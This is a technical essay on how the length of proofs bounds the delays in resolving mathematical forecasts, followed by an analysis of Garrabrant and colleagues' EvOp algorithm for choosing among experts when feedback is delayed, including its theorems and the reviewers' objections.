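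## How long a proof can keep a forecaster waiting

When the answers are proofs, a limit on the delays has to come from a limit on the length of proofs. In the standard deductive process, a theorem appears on the day whose number equals the length of its shortest proof in characters. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, writes $\lVert\phi\rVert_T$ for the length of the shortest proof of $\phi$ in a theory $T$, and sets it to infinity if there is none. To refute $\phi$ is to prove its negation $\neg\phi$, so a forecast of $\phi$ on day $n$ has a proof delay of

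$$\min\bigl(\lVert\phi\rVert_T,\ \lVert\neg\phi\rVert_T\bigr)-n$$

days, or zero if this number is negative.

The length also depends on the formal system, but usually not by much. Pudlak reports that the most common systems for first-order logic can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in length. The main exceptions are "cut-free" systems, which in effect forbid lemmas. Removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of stacked exponentials. The proofs in this section may use lemmas.

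Besides being predictable, unpredictable or infinite, proof delays can jump about between sentences that look alike.

### Delays that grow on schedule

If we know how long a program runs, we also know a day by which the deductive process will have settled any question about its output. A step-by-step record of the run is a proof of the output, and its length is polynomial in the running time. A shorter proof may settle the question sooner.

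The $10^n$-th digit of pi has a schedule of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues also use a sequence with much faster growth, the digits of pi at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$. The Ackermann function $\mathrm{Ack}$ is easy to define but grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In its usual form, the positions for $n=1$, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61. For $n=4$ the position is

$$2^{2^{2^{65536}}}-3,$$

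a number too long to write out. No physical computer could reach that digit by working through the digits in order, yet anyone can give a formula for a day by which the deductive process will have settled it.

With such a schedule, the bounds for delayed answers become explicit functions of $n$. They are as useless for the Ackermann digits as for the $10^n$-th digits, but the forecaster can at least work out beforehand that they will be.

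### No computable limit for all theorems

We might hope for a schedule that covers all of mathematics, a function $b$ such that every theorem of $\ell$ characters has a proof of at most $b(\ell)$ characters. No computable function has this property. If one did, a program could decide whether any given sentence $\phi$ is a theorem of Peano arithmetic:

1. Count the characters of $\phi$ and compute $b(\ell)$.
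2. Write out every string of at most $b(\ell)$ characters and check whether it is a proof of $\phi$.
3. Answer "theorem" if one of the strings is a proof, and "not a theorem" otherwise, since $b$ rules out longer proofs.

Such a program could also decide which programs halt. If a program $p$ halts, the record of its run proves that it does. If $p$ runs forever, Peano arithmetic does not prove that it halts, assuming that the theory proves no false sentences of this kind. So "$p$ halts" is a theorem exactly when $p$ halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide halting in general, because we could write a program that runs any supposed halting test on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. Therefore $b$ cannot exist. Pudlak draws the same conclusion for first-order logic without any axioms of arithmetic, where provability is also undecidable.

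The longest wait for a theorem of $\ell$ characters, $B(\ell)$, is still finite, because there are only finitely many sentences of that length. No computable function is at least $B(\ell)$ for every $\ell$. Every computable function therefore falls short at infinitely many lengths, because we could correct finitely many shortfalls with a table of exceptions. So for any computable schedule the forecaster adopts, proofs of infinitely many theorems arrive later than it allows.

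We can write down theorems that the deductive process proves very late. For a large number $N$ with a short description, Gödel's methods let us express in arithmetic the sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic of at most $N$ characters". If the sentence had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also refute it by checking that proof, and would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. It is also provable, because checking every string of at most $N$ characters shows that none is a proof of it. For $N=10^{100}$ the sentence is short, but the deductive process needs more than $10^{100}$ days to settle it.

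A sentence can require a long proof without referring to itself. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a result of Friedman and Pudlak on the statement that a theory such as Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most $N$ characters. Every proof of this statement within the theory has more than $N^\varepsilon$ characters, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. This is because the statement implies a self-referential sentence like the one above, so a short proof of the statement would yield an impossibly short proof of that sentence. Pudlak also proved an upper bound of $N^k$ on the length of the shortest proof, for some constant $k$, so the delay lies between two powers of $N$.

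Some weaker theories do have a computable limit. Presburger arithmetic covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, and a program can decide every sentence in it. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, show that under one natural choice of axioms, every true sentence has a proof at most triple exponential in the length of the sentence. Leaving constants aside, the limit for a sentence of length $\ell$ is $2^{2^{2^{\ell}}}$, which already has more than a billion digits when $\ell=5$. So a forecaster in Presburger arithmetic could have a universal schedule, but it would be too long to be practical.

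### The same theorem under different axioms

How long a sentence takes to prove also depends on the axioms, even when two sets of axioms have the same theorems. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two such sets for Presburger arithmetic. One contains an induction axiom for every formula. The other replaces these with an axiom for each prime $p$, which states that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, ..., or $p-1$ when divided by $p$.

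The test case is the sentence that every number can be divided with remainder by every positive number up to $2^{2^n}$. The sentence is short because a recursive definition of multiplication can roughly square its range at each step, so $n$ steps are enough to reach $2^{2^n}$. With the induction axioms, it has a proof of length polynomial in $n$, but with the remainder axioms, every proof has more than $2^{2^n-1}$ characters, which is over two billion for $n=5$.

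To prove the lower bound, Pakhomov and Daoud build a number system for a prime $p$ in the relevant range. It contains the ordinary numbers and all expressions $aX+b$, where $b$ is an integer and $a$ is a positive fraction whose denominator has only prime factors below $p$. This system satisfies the remainder axioms for all primes below $p$, but $X$ has no remainder on division by $p$, since the division would require the missing fraction $1/p$. The sentence is therefore false in this system, so no proof of it can rely only on the axioms for smaller primes. There is always a prime $p$ between $2^{2^n-1}$ and $2^{2^n}$, and the length of its axiom exceeds $p$ because the axiom lists every possible remainder.

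If one theory is stronger than another, the difference in proof length can exceed every computable limit. In 1936 Gödel announced a result of this kind, now known as the speed-up theorem. It compares Peano arithmetic with second-order arithmetic, which also allows statements about sets of numbers. No computable function takes the length of a theorem's shortest proof in second-order arithmetic and gives a limit on the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic. The same holds for each further step, such as from second-order to third-order arithmetic.

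Gödel measured proof length in steps and never provided a proof of his theorem. Buss reports that Mostowski in 1952 and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971 proved the version that measures length in characters, which determines the day a theorem appears in the standard deductive process. The first publicly known proof of Gödel's version is in Buss's *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (1994).

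Pudlak presents Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's proof in a few lines. Let $T$ be Peano arithmetic and $\alpha$ a sentence that $T$ neither proves nor refutes. If we add $\alpha$ to $T$ as an axiom, the stronger theory has a short proof of "$\alpha$ or $\phi$" for any sentence $\phi$, because $\alpha$ is an axiom. If some computable function limited how much longer proofs in $T$ can be than proofs in the stronger theory, we could compute a length within which $T$ must prove "$\alpha$ or $\phi$" if it proves it at all, and a program could search up to that length. But $T$ proves "$\alpha$ or $\phi$" exactly when $\phi$ follows from $T$ and $\neg\alpha$ together. The program would therefore decide which sentences follow from $T$ and $\neg\alpha$, which is impossible for any consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic.

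The theorem implies that a mathematician who accepts one extra axiom may know the answer today, while a forecaster must wait for the official database, which accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic. No computable function of the mathematician's proof bounds that wait in every case. The consistency statements show how an extra axiom can shorten a proof. If we add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom, the statement that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction within $N$ characters is a special case, and its proof is little longer than a description of $N$.

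### Sentences that are never settled

If Peano arithmetic proves no false sentences, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so a forecast of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has an infinite delay. Undecidable sentences can also concern ordinary programs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. The deductive process can settle the output for any particular input by running the program, but it never settles the true sentence that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for every input.

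A forecaster cannot learn that a sentence is undecidable just by waiting. By day $n$ the deductive process has ruled out only proofs and refutations of up to $n$ characters. No computable function bounds the length of proofs, so the forecaster cannot calculate a day after which the sentence, if still unsettled, must be undecidable.

No other method identifies all undecidable sentences either. If a program could list them, we could run it alongside the deductive process, and every sentence would eventually turn up as proved, refuted or undecidable. This would again let us decide which sentences are theorems. Mathematicians can recognize some undecidable sentences by working in a stronger theory, as they do with the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but no such theory is enough to identify them all.

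A forecaster can still find out whether a sentence has a proof of at most $n$ characters, since a program can check every string up to that length. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could do this for first-order logic. The number of steps needed to try every string grows exponentially with $n$. Gödel wrote that if some machine needed only a number of steps proportional to $n$ or $n^2$, one could choose $n$ so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless.

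Gödel's scenario is still possible, though unlikely. Buss proved in 1995 that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to $n$, which doesn't rule it out. The task is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other search problems, and Buss argues that mathematics is probably too hard for such a method to exist. Even a very fast machine would not detect undecidable sentences, because it would give the same negative answer for a theorem whose shortest proof has $n+1$ characters.

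### Computable delays along a single sequence

The delays of mathematical forecasts are computable for any particular sequence of decidable sentences that a program can write out. Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\ldots$ be such a sequence, with $\phi_n$ due for a forecast on day $n$. To compute the delay of the $n$-th forecast, a program can write down $\phi_n$, run the deductive process until it proves or refutes $\phi_n$, and subtract $n$ from the day on which that happens. The search must end, because $\phi_n$ is decidable. This works for the Ackermann digits and for the individual inputs of the slow program.

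The earlier theorem is about a different function, one that has to cover every theorem of a given length. If we try the same search on a list of all sentences in order of length, it will reach an undecidable sentence and never end. We cannot remove these sentences beforehand, because no program can identify them all.

The order of the list matters more than which theorems are on it. To illustrate this with an example that is not from the papers, go through all strings of characters in order of length. If the $n$-th string is a proof, let $\phi_n$ be the theorem it proves, and otherwise let $\phi_n$ be "1+1=2". Every theorem of Peano arithmetic appears on this list. Apart from "1+1=2" in the first few days, each $\phi_n$ is already settled by day $n$, because the $n$-th string has at most $n$ characters. The difficulty is now in the order, since no computable function of a theorem's length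 bounds how far down the list it first appears.

Each sequence of decidable sentences has a computable function $g$ that bounds its delays, but no single $g$ works for all sequences. Given any computable $g$, let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "This sentence has no proof of at most $n+g(n)$ characters". A program can write these sentences quickly because it only has to include the definition of $g$, not compute its values. Each sentence is provable but takes more than $g(n)$ days to settle. An algorithm meant to learn from every sequence therefore cannot have a convergence rate based on a single computable bound on the delays.

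In their work on unbounded delays, Garrabrant and colleagues also use a limit $g(n)$ that may grow with $n$. They point out that this limit is infinite if the outcomes come from running a universal machine (one that can execute any program) on different inputs, because some of these runs never produce an output.

A forecaster cannot always know a computable delay in advance. For the digits of pi, a short formula gives a date, but the general method is to run the deductive process until the answer arrives, so the forecaster learns the length of the wait only when it ends. Some theorems on logical induction avoid part of this problem by using deferral functions, which map each day to a later one and take time at most polynomial in the later day's number to compute.

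### Similar sentences with very different delays

Even when every delay is finite, similar sentences can have very different delays. Suppose that a deductive process settles the sentence "there are positive whole numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x^2=ny^2+1$" by trying $y=1,2,3$ and so on, at a million values a day. It succeeds at $y=4$ for $n=60$, since $31^2=60\cdot4^2+1$, and at $y=8$ for $n=62$. For $n=61$, the smallest solution has $y=226{,}153{,}980$, which the process reaches on day 227. (The solutions are well known, but the speed of the search is invented.) A forecaster who had watched the process settle the cases 60 and 62 within seconds would have had no reason to expect such a long delay for 61.

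A better deductive process would remove this gap. Multiplying out the solution for $n=61$ gives a short proof, so a process that goes through proofs in order of length would settle all three sentences at nearly the same time. But no deductive process removes all such gaps. Among sentences of the same length, some are trivial, such as "$\phi$ or not $\phi$", while for any computable limit we choose, others take longer than that to settle.

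Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that alternates between facts about which programs halt and the $10^n$-th digits of pi. The delay before each digit arrives follows a formula, while the facts about halting may arrive at once, after an unpredictable time, or never. The forecaster can learn little about the next delay from recent ones, and a single answer that never arrives makes the average delay infinite. Bounds that treat delays as random draws with a finite mean therefore do not apply. The forecaster might still learn to predict the digits well if missing answers about halting do not interfere with how it judges those predictions.

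### Delays that depend on the answer

The delay may also depend on whether the sentence is true. If a program halts, the deductive process eventually proves it by running the program. If the program runs forever, a proof has to show why it never stops, for example by identifying a repeating pattern in its behavior. For some programs that never halt, the theory has no such proof.

Suppose that 60 of 100 programs halt, and that the theory can prove that 25 of the other 40 run forever but can't prove whether the remaining 15 halt. For each program, there is a sentence saying that it halts. The deductive process eventually settles 85 of these sentences, 60 of which are true. About 71% of the settled programs (60/85) therefore halt, compared with 60% of all the programs.

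Scoring forecasts only on settled sentences is misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 programs halt, 25 provably don't, and the other 15 never halt but can't be proved not to. A forecaster who gives every program a 60% chance of halting has the right frequency, but expects only 51 of the 85 settled programs to halt, when 60 do. A forecaster who says 71% looks almost perfectly calibrated on the settled programs, but expects 71 of all 100 to halt, which is 11 too many. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the other 15 will never be settled. The bias can be even larger earlier on. If 30 of the first 32 settled programs halt, the observed frequency is 94%.

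In general, let $q$ be the share of sentences that are true, $a$ the share of true sentences that the deductive process has settled, and $b$ the share of false sentences that it has settled. Then the share of true sentences among the settled ones is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.6, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 25/40. If some sentences are true and some false, the formula gives the correct share $q$ only if $a$ and $b$ are equal. The settled cases do not reveal whether they are, because both depend on how many of the unsettled sentences are true. (The bounds in which a delay merely adds to the regret assume this problem away.)

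For halting programs, the forecaster has a partial remedy. Only non-halting programs can stay unsettled forever, so the forecaster can count every unsettled program as non-halting. The estimate is then the number of programs that have halted so far, divided by 100. It never exceeds 60%, and it reaches 60% on the day the deductive process settles the last of the 60 halting programs. The estimate therefore converges to the truth, but without a rate, because no computable function of the programs' length bounds when that day comes. The forecaster also cannot tell when it has passed.

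The remedy also requires knowing which of the two answers might never be proved. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a finite calculation can refute it by checking a counterexample, but if it is true, a proof may not exist. A forecaster should therefore count unsettled sentences of this form as true. The twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. No finite calculation of this kind could confirm or refute it, so neither true nor false is a safe default.

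## Comparing forecasters while most of their guesses are unsettled

A forecaster who chooses among several experts has to judge them on the answers that have arrived so far. If most answers are missing, the wrong expert can look best, and waiting longer may not correct this. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a case in which this happens repeatedly, then give an algorithm, EvOp (short for "eventually optimal"), that still finds the right expert.

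The paper mostly concerns random outcomes instead of mathematical sentences. For random outcomes, the random process and the answers so far determine the correct probability of each outcome, so we can check whether an algorithm finds it. Experts may abstain on some days.

### A thousand forecasts of one coin

The process tosses a fair coin and uses the result as the outcome for one day. It uses a second coin for the next ten days, a third for the next hundred days, and the $k$-th for $10^{k-1}$ days. The forecaster learns how each coin landed only after making all the forecasts that depend on it, so the correct forecast is 0.5 every day.

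Consider three experts. The fair expert always gives heads a probability of 0.5, the heads gambler 1, and the tails gambler 0. Suppose that the fourth coin lands heads. By the end of its last day, each expert has made 1,111 forecasts. Under squared error, the fair expert has lost 0.25 on each forecast, or 277.75 in total. The heads gambler has lost nothing on the last 1,000 days and at most 1 on each of the 111 days before, so at most 111 in total. The fair expert's regret is therefore at least 166.75, just over 15% of 1,111. If the coin lands tails, the same bound holds with the tails gambler in place of the heads gambler.

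At the end of each coin's block, that coin accounts for more than nine tenths of the $n$ days so far, so one of the gamblers has lost at most $n/10$. The fair expert has lost $n/4$, so its regret is at least $0.15n$.

Other forecasters do no better on average. No one can forecast an unknown fair coin with an expected squared error below 0.25, so every forecaster has an expected total loss of at least $n/4$ and an expected regret of at least $0.15n$. (The paper uses a longer argument that follows the forecaster's mistakes coin by coin.) The regret can be somewhat lower in a single run. A forecaster who happened to predict the first three coins perfectly and then forecast 0.5 for the fourth could have a regret of 139, or 12.5% of $n$.

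The doubling blocks showed that average regret need not shrink when delays are proportional to time. In the coin environment, ranking by regret also puts the correct expert below a gambler at the end of every block. An algorithm that copies the expert with the lowest loss so far would predict 1 throughout the block after a heads and 0 throughout the block after a tails. Its expected loss would be 0.5 a day, twice that of the correct expert.

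The formal feedback rule differs from this story. It states that the observation on day $n$ reveals the first

$$\left\lceil \log_{10}\left(\tfrac{9}{10}\,n\right)\right\rceil$$

outcomes. This expression equals 1 from day 2 to day 11, 2 from day 12 to day 111, and 3 from day 112 to day 1,111, so it counts the coins that are finished. But an outcome is the result for one day, not for one coin. On day 112 the rule reveals the outcomes of days 1, 2 and 3, which belong to the first two coins, whereas in the story the forecaster already knows three. The third coin is first in use on day 12, and the rule does not reveal that day's outcome until day 111,111,111,112. Replacing "outcomes" with "coins" makes the rule match the story. The regret argument works under both readings, because the forecaster never sees a coin while forecasting it. The calculations below follow the story.

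Deterministic computations could produce the same pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a physics simulator in which one chaotic subsystem appears many times in large environments. An expert who bets on a particular behavior of that subsystem will be right or wrong on many forecasts at once.

### Choosing the expert before or after the tosses

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned anonymous reviews of the paper while it was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues worked. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one reviewer doubts the regret argument and believes that the fair expert's regret vanishes in expectation. Whether it does depends on the order of two operations. Write $L$ for the forecaster's total loss and $L_i$ for that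 of expert $i$. The two candidates are

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_i\,(L-L_i)\Bigr]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_i\,\mathbb E\,[L-L_i].$$

The paper defines expected regret by the expression on the left, which uses the best expert after the coins have landed. The expression on the right, often called pseudo-regret, fixes an expert before averaging over all coin outcomes. Each gambler's expected loss is $n/2$, which is $n/4$ more than the fair expert's, so the fair expert's pseudo-regret against the full list of three is zero. The reviewer and the paper are both right, because the reviewer's claim is about pseudo-regret and the paper uses its own definition of regret.

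Total loss is therefore still a sound basis for comparing experts, provided that we average it over all possible runs. The forecaster sees only one run. Usually that is enough, because independent errors average out. If each of the 1,111 days had its own coin, the heads gambler's average loss would have a standard deviation of 0.015 around its expected value of 0.5. With four coins the standard deviation is 0.45. It stays there as more days pass, because the latest coin always accounts for about 90% of them. (These figures are not from the paper.)

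Another reviewer asked why the paper does not use the exponentially weighted average forecaster, a standard method that averages the experts' forecasts, giving each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as its loss grows. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that he and his coauthors had designed the coin environment to show this method failing. Suppose, using numbers that are not his, that the fourth coin lands heads and the method multiplies an expert's weight by $e^{-0.1}$ for each point of loss. The heads gambler then has more than ten million times the weight of the fair expert, and the method forecasts almost exactly 1 as the fifth coin's 10,000 days begin.

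A lower learning rate does not solve the problem. Under the bounds based on total delay, the rate here should be of order $1/n$. With a rate of exactly $1/n$ and equal starting weights, the forecast at the start of each block is between 0.62 and 0.65 after a heads and between 0.35 and 0.38 after a tails, however many coins the forecaster has seen.

### Giving later days less weight

We could instead give later days less weight in the comparison. If the loss on day $n$ has weight $1/(10n)$, the second coin gets a total weight of 0.20, and each later coin gets about 0.23. A gambler then can't recover all its earlier losses with a single toss, and the fair expert does better in the long run.

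This works only if the blocks grow no faster than expected. In Garrabrant and colleagues' second environment, the process uses the $k$-th coin $10^{10^k}$ times. With the same weights, the total for the $k$-th coin is about $0.2\times10^k$. Each coin's total is about ten times the previous coin's, so the latest coin again contributes about 90% of the sum over all coins so far.

Any other fixed weights fail too, by an argument that goes slightly beyond the paper. If the weights add up to infinity, some environment has blocks long enough for each to outweigh all earlier ones by nine to one. If they add up to a finite number, the early days have nearly all the weight, and later evidence may be unable to correct a wrong ranking. One could tailor the weights to a known environment, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that this amounts to building in the optimal forecaster from the start. (Logical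 induction faces a similar problem with clustered outcomes, and some of its theorems use "patient" weightings, which limit the weight that can fall between a forecast and its answer.)

### Waiting for each answer

EvOp compares experts only on separated subsequences, which consist of forecasts made on days $s_1<s_2<s_3<\cdots$ such that the outcome of the forecast from day $s_{i-1}$ is known by day $s_i$. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a subsequence "independent", although the outcomes in it may be statistically dependent.

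In the coin environment, a separated subsequence contains at most one forecast of each coin. A gambler who guesses a coin correctly therefore gains one success instead of a thousand, and evidence accumulates as it does over independent flips. After 100 coins, the heads gambler's average loss on such a subsequence has a standard deviation of only 0.05.

The drawback is that EvOp leaves out nearly all the data. Only four of the first 1,111 forecasts count, and by the time a hundred count, the forecaster has made more than $10^{99}$. BOLD, the algorithm of Joulani and colleagues, also uses separated subsequences, one for each of its copies, but together they include every forecast.

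EvOp uses a different subsequence, called a test sequence, for each pair of experts $i$ and $j$ and each whole number $m$. It builds the sequence as follows:

1. Wait for a day on which both experts make a forecast and the forecasts differ by more than $1/m$.
2. Select that day's forecasts and ignore all others until the answer arrives.
3. Record how much each expert lost, and return to step 1.

This procedure selects a forecast before its outcome is known, then waits for that outcome. The record is therefore unbiased even if true sentences settle sooner than false ones, provided every outcome eventually arrives.

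### How EvOp scores experts

For each test sequence, EvOp computes a relative score for expert $i$ against expert $j$. Lower scores are better for $i$. If $\ell^i_t$ is the loss of expert $i$ on day $t$, the relative score after $n$ days is

$$S_n(i,j,m)=\sum_{t}\left(\ell^i_t-\ell^j_t-\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{2m^2}\right),$$

where the sum covers the days in the test sequence whose answers have arrived. The constant $\rho$ measures how strongly the loss function curves and is 2 for squared error, and $\varepsilon$ is any number between 0 and 1. The last term is a small handicap in favor of the expert under review.

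EvOp then finds the comparison that looks worst for each expert:

$$M_n(i)=\max_{j\ge1,\;m\ge0}\bigl(i-j-m+S_n(i,j,m)\bigr).$$

Each day, EvOp copies the forecast of the expert with the smallest $M_n(i)$ among those who make a forecast. For $m=0$ the required difference $1/m$ counts as infinite, so the test sequence is empty and $M_n(i)$ is at least $i-1$. Experts further down the list therefore start at a disadvantage. Because of the terms $-j$ and $-m$, a comparison needs more evidence to count against an expert if the rival is far down the list or the differences are small. These terms also let EvOp handle an infinite list, since only finitely many comparisons can affect its choice on any day.

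As an example that is not in the paper, let experts 1, 2 and 3 be the heads gambler, the tails gambler and the fair expert, with $\varepsilon=1/2$. The scores $M_n$ start at 0, 1 and 2, so EvOp copies the heads gambler at first. The heads gambler's forecasts differ from the fair expert's by 0.5, so we can use $m=3$ to compare them, which gives a handicap of $1/18$. Each heads changes the gambler's relative score by $-0.25-1/18$, and each tails changes it by $0.75-1/18$. If half of the coins land heads, the score rises by about 0.19 per coin on average.

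After 38 coins with 19 heads, the relative score is 7.39 and $M_n(1)$ is $1-3-3+7.39=2.39$. The tails gambler's score is 3.39 and the fair expert's is still 2, so EvOp now copies the fair expert. This switch takes about $10^{37}$ forecasts in the coin environment, but it would have taken less than three months with a new coin every day and prompt answers.

### Why the correct expert wins

An expert is Bayes-optimal if each of its forecasts has the lowest possible expected loss given all the answers so far. Under squared error, a forecast that differs from the optimal one by $d$ has an expected loss $d^2$ higher. For the loss functions in the paper, the difference is at least $\rho d^2/2$. Every forecast in a test sequence has $d>1/m$, so an expert's expected loss on each one is at least $\rho/(2m^2)$ higher than a Bayes-optimal expert's. The handicap is smaller than this difference because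 $\varepsilon$ is less than 1.

If an expert differs from a Bayes-optimal rival by more than $1/m$ infinitely often, the expert's relative score goes to infinity with probability 1. Each comparison raises that score by at least $(1-\varepsilon)\rho/2m^2$ on average, and because the comparisons never stop, random fluctuations cannot offset this growth indefinitely.

The Bayes-optimal expert's score, by contrast, stays bounded with probability 1. Its relative score against any rival tends to fall, but a lucky rival can push it up for a while. If we leave out the handicap, the chance that the relative score is $x$ or more after a given number of comparisons is at most $e^{-bx}$, where $b$ is $\rho$ divided by the square of the steepest slope of the loss function. For squared error, $b$ is $1/2$. EvOp needs separated subsequences for this bound. In the full record of the coin environment, one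 lucky toss counts a thousand times, but in a separated subsequence each answer arrives before the next comparison starts, so a rival's past luck doesn't affect its luck in the next comparison.

The handicap extends this bound from a single day to all days. After $t$ comparisons, a rival needs luck of $x+t\rho\varepsilon/2m^2$ to push the score up to $x$. The chance of this shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows, so the sum of the chances over all $t$ is finite, and it is small when $x$ is large. The terms $-j$ and $-m$ likewise keep the total finite when we sum over infinitely many rivals.

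One step in the published proof treats a factor that grows like $m^2$ as if it were constant. The error is harmless because the terms shrink exponentially in $m$, so their sum is still finite. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy found more serious gaps in an earlier version. For example, the proof applied a bound for a fixed number of comparisons to a random number of them. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that Taylor had written clarifications, which the team added to the paper.

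Now let $B$ be a bound on the Bayes-optimal expert's score. EvOp never copies an expert with a score above $B$ on a day when the Bayes-optimal expert makes a forecast. Since $M_n(i)$ is at least $i-1$, only finitely many experts can ever have a score of $B$ or less. Any of these whose forecasts keep differing from the optimal ones will eventually exceed $B$ for good. The others either stop making forecasts on the same days or come to agree with the Bayes-optimal expert, and so EvOp comes to agree with it too. This is Theorem 1 of the paper. For any Bayes-optimal expert $f$ on the list that makes forecasts on days $s_1,s_2,\ldots$,

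$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\bigl|\,\ell^{\,\mathrm{EvOp}}_{s_n}-\ell^{\,f}_{s_n}\bigr|=0$$

with probability 1.

### What Theorem 1 requires

The theorem guarantees that the difference in loss goes to zero for individual forecasts, which is stronger than vanishing average regret. But it also assumes much more, namely that the list contains an expert who makes the best possible forecast every time it makes one. If the best available expert is only very good, Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee and leave the problem to future work.

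A very good expert can fail because the test sequence may not be representative. Suppose the outcome is 1 on every odd day and 0 on every even day, but delays leave only odd days in the test sequence. One expert always predicts 0.9 and another always predicts 0.3. The second has the lower average loss over all days, 0.29 compared with 0.41. But on odd days the first loses 0.01 and the second 0.49, so EvOp will come to prefer the first. A Bayes-optimal expert has the lowest expected loss on every day, so it avoids this problem whichever days the test sequence contains.

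One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers thought that assuming an expert is Bayes-optimal on both short and long computations avoids most of the difficulty. If an expert is Bayes-optimal on both, its success on the short ones is already good evidence about how it will do on the long ones. In mathematics, the hard part is knowing whether any efficient expert has this property.

The theorem also requires that every outcome the Bayes-optimal expert forecasts is eventually revealed. If an answer never arrives, a test sequence that includes that forecast never advances past it, and the relative score stops changing. An expert can avoid this by abstaining from questions that may never be answered. In the mixture of halting facts and digits of pi, for example, an expert who forecasts only the digits meets the requirement. Its test sequences never include a halting fact, so missing answers about halting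 do not affect how EvOp evaluates it.

Even when the theorem applies, the probabilities need not be logically consistent with each other. For example, the probability that a program will halt with output 1 and the probability that it won't should add up to about 1, but Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect this of EvOp's forecasts.

### A bound that iterates the delay

Theorem 1 gives no convergence rate. Theorem 2 does, under further assumptions. The list of experts must be finite, all experts must make a forecast every day, and every other expert must keep disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal one by more than some fixed $1/m$. The bound uses two increasing functions:

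- $g(t)$ is a day by which the answer to the forecast of day $t$ has arrived.
- $h(t)$ is a day before which every other expert will have disagreed with the Bayes-optimal one again after day $t$.

If we start on day 1, the first answer arrives by day $g(1)$, and the next useful disagreement occurs by day $h(g(1))$. The answer to that forecast is also delayed, so the two steps repeat. After $t$ comparisons the day is at most $(h\circ g)^t(1)$, where each of the $t$ rounds applies $g$ and then $h$.

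The theorem as printed gives a day $N\propto(h\circ g)^{\log p}(1)$, after which EvOp's forecasts equal those of the Bayes-optimal expert with probability at least $1-p$. This cannot be literally right, since $\log p$ is negative for any $p$ below 1 and $h\circ g$ cannot be iterated a negative number of times here. According to the proof in the appendix, the chance of failure after $t$ comparisons shrinks exponentially in $t$, so the exponent should be of order $\log(1/p)$, the number of comparisons needed to get that chance below $p$. The constant of proportionality should also multiply the number of iterations rather than $N$, which makes an enormous difference if $h\circ g$ grows quickly.

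The table shows how the day grows for three choices of $h\circ g$, starting from day 1.

| Iterations | $n+100$ | $2n$ | $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 201 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 301 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 401 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 501 | 32 | $2^{65{,}536}$ |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1,024 | a tower of ten 2s |

With $n+100$, each comparison takes another hundred days, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with time. With $2n$, each comparison doubles the wait, and $N$ grows like a power of $1/p$. When delays are proportional to time like this, no forecaster can guarantee that average regret shrinks. EvOp has an explicit bound in this case because the theorem assumes that one expert on the list is exactly right every day, and because the bound is on the time it takes to find that expert, not on the regret. With $2^n$, the fifth comparison already comes too late to be made in practice.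 The $10^n$-th digits of pi have exponential delays like these.

The constants are also large. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds "weak" is an understatement. For the three experts in the coin environment, with squared error, $\varepsilon=1/2$ and $m=3$, the appendix's formula gives about 7,000 comparisons to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, though the paper does not work out this case. Each comparison needs a new coin, so the number of the day in question has about 7,000 digits. In the worked example, EvOp switched to the fair expert after 38 coins.

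The same argument limits how much EvOp can lose by copying the wrong experts. With probability at least $1-p$, its total loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal expert by at most $N$ times the largest possible loss on one day. The paper states this limit for EvOp's total loss, but it can only hold for the excess, since even the fair expert loses a quarter of a point every day.

If some answer never arrives, $g$ is infinite and so is the bound. Theorem 2 requires every expert to make a forecast every day, so an expert cannot avoid undecidable sentences by abstaining. For the mixture of halting facts and digits, Theorem 1 can still apply to an expert who forecasts only the digits, but Theorem 2 gives no date. Even when every sentence is decidable, the forecaster may have no way to learn the values of $g$ except by waiting for the answers.

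### From random outcomes to mathematics

Both theorems hold for outcomes that come from a random process. The truth values of mathematical sentences form one fixed sequence, so it is unclear what a result that holds "with probability 1" implies for them. Garrabrant and colleagues look for an answer in algorithmic randomness, a theory of which individual sequences count as random. Under Martin-Löf's 1966 definition, a sequence is random if it has every computably checkable property that a randomly generated sequence has with probability 1.

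According to the paper, the two facts behind Theorem 1 are properties of this kind: wrong experts' scores go to infinity, and a Bayes-optimal expert's score stays bounded. EvOp therefore also converges on any single sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's $\Omega$, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. But this result is of no use for forecasting, because the digits of $\Omega$ contain no computable pattern and no computable expert can do better than predicting 0.5 every time.

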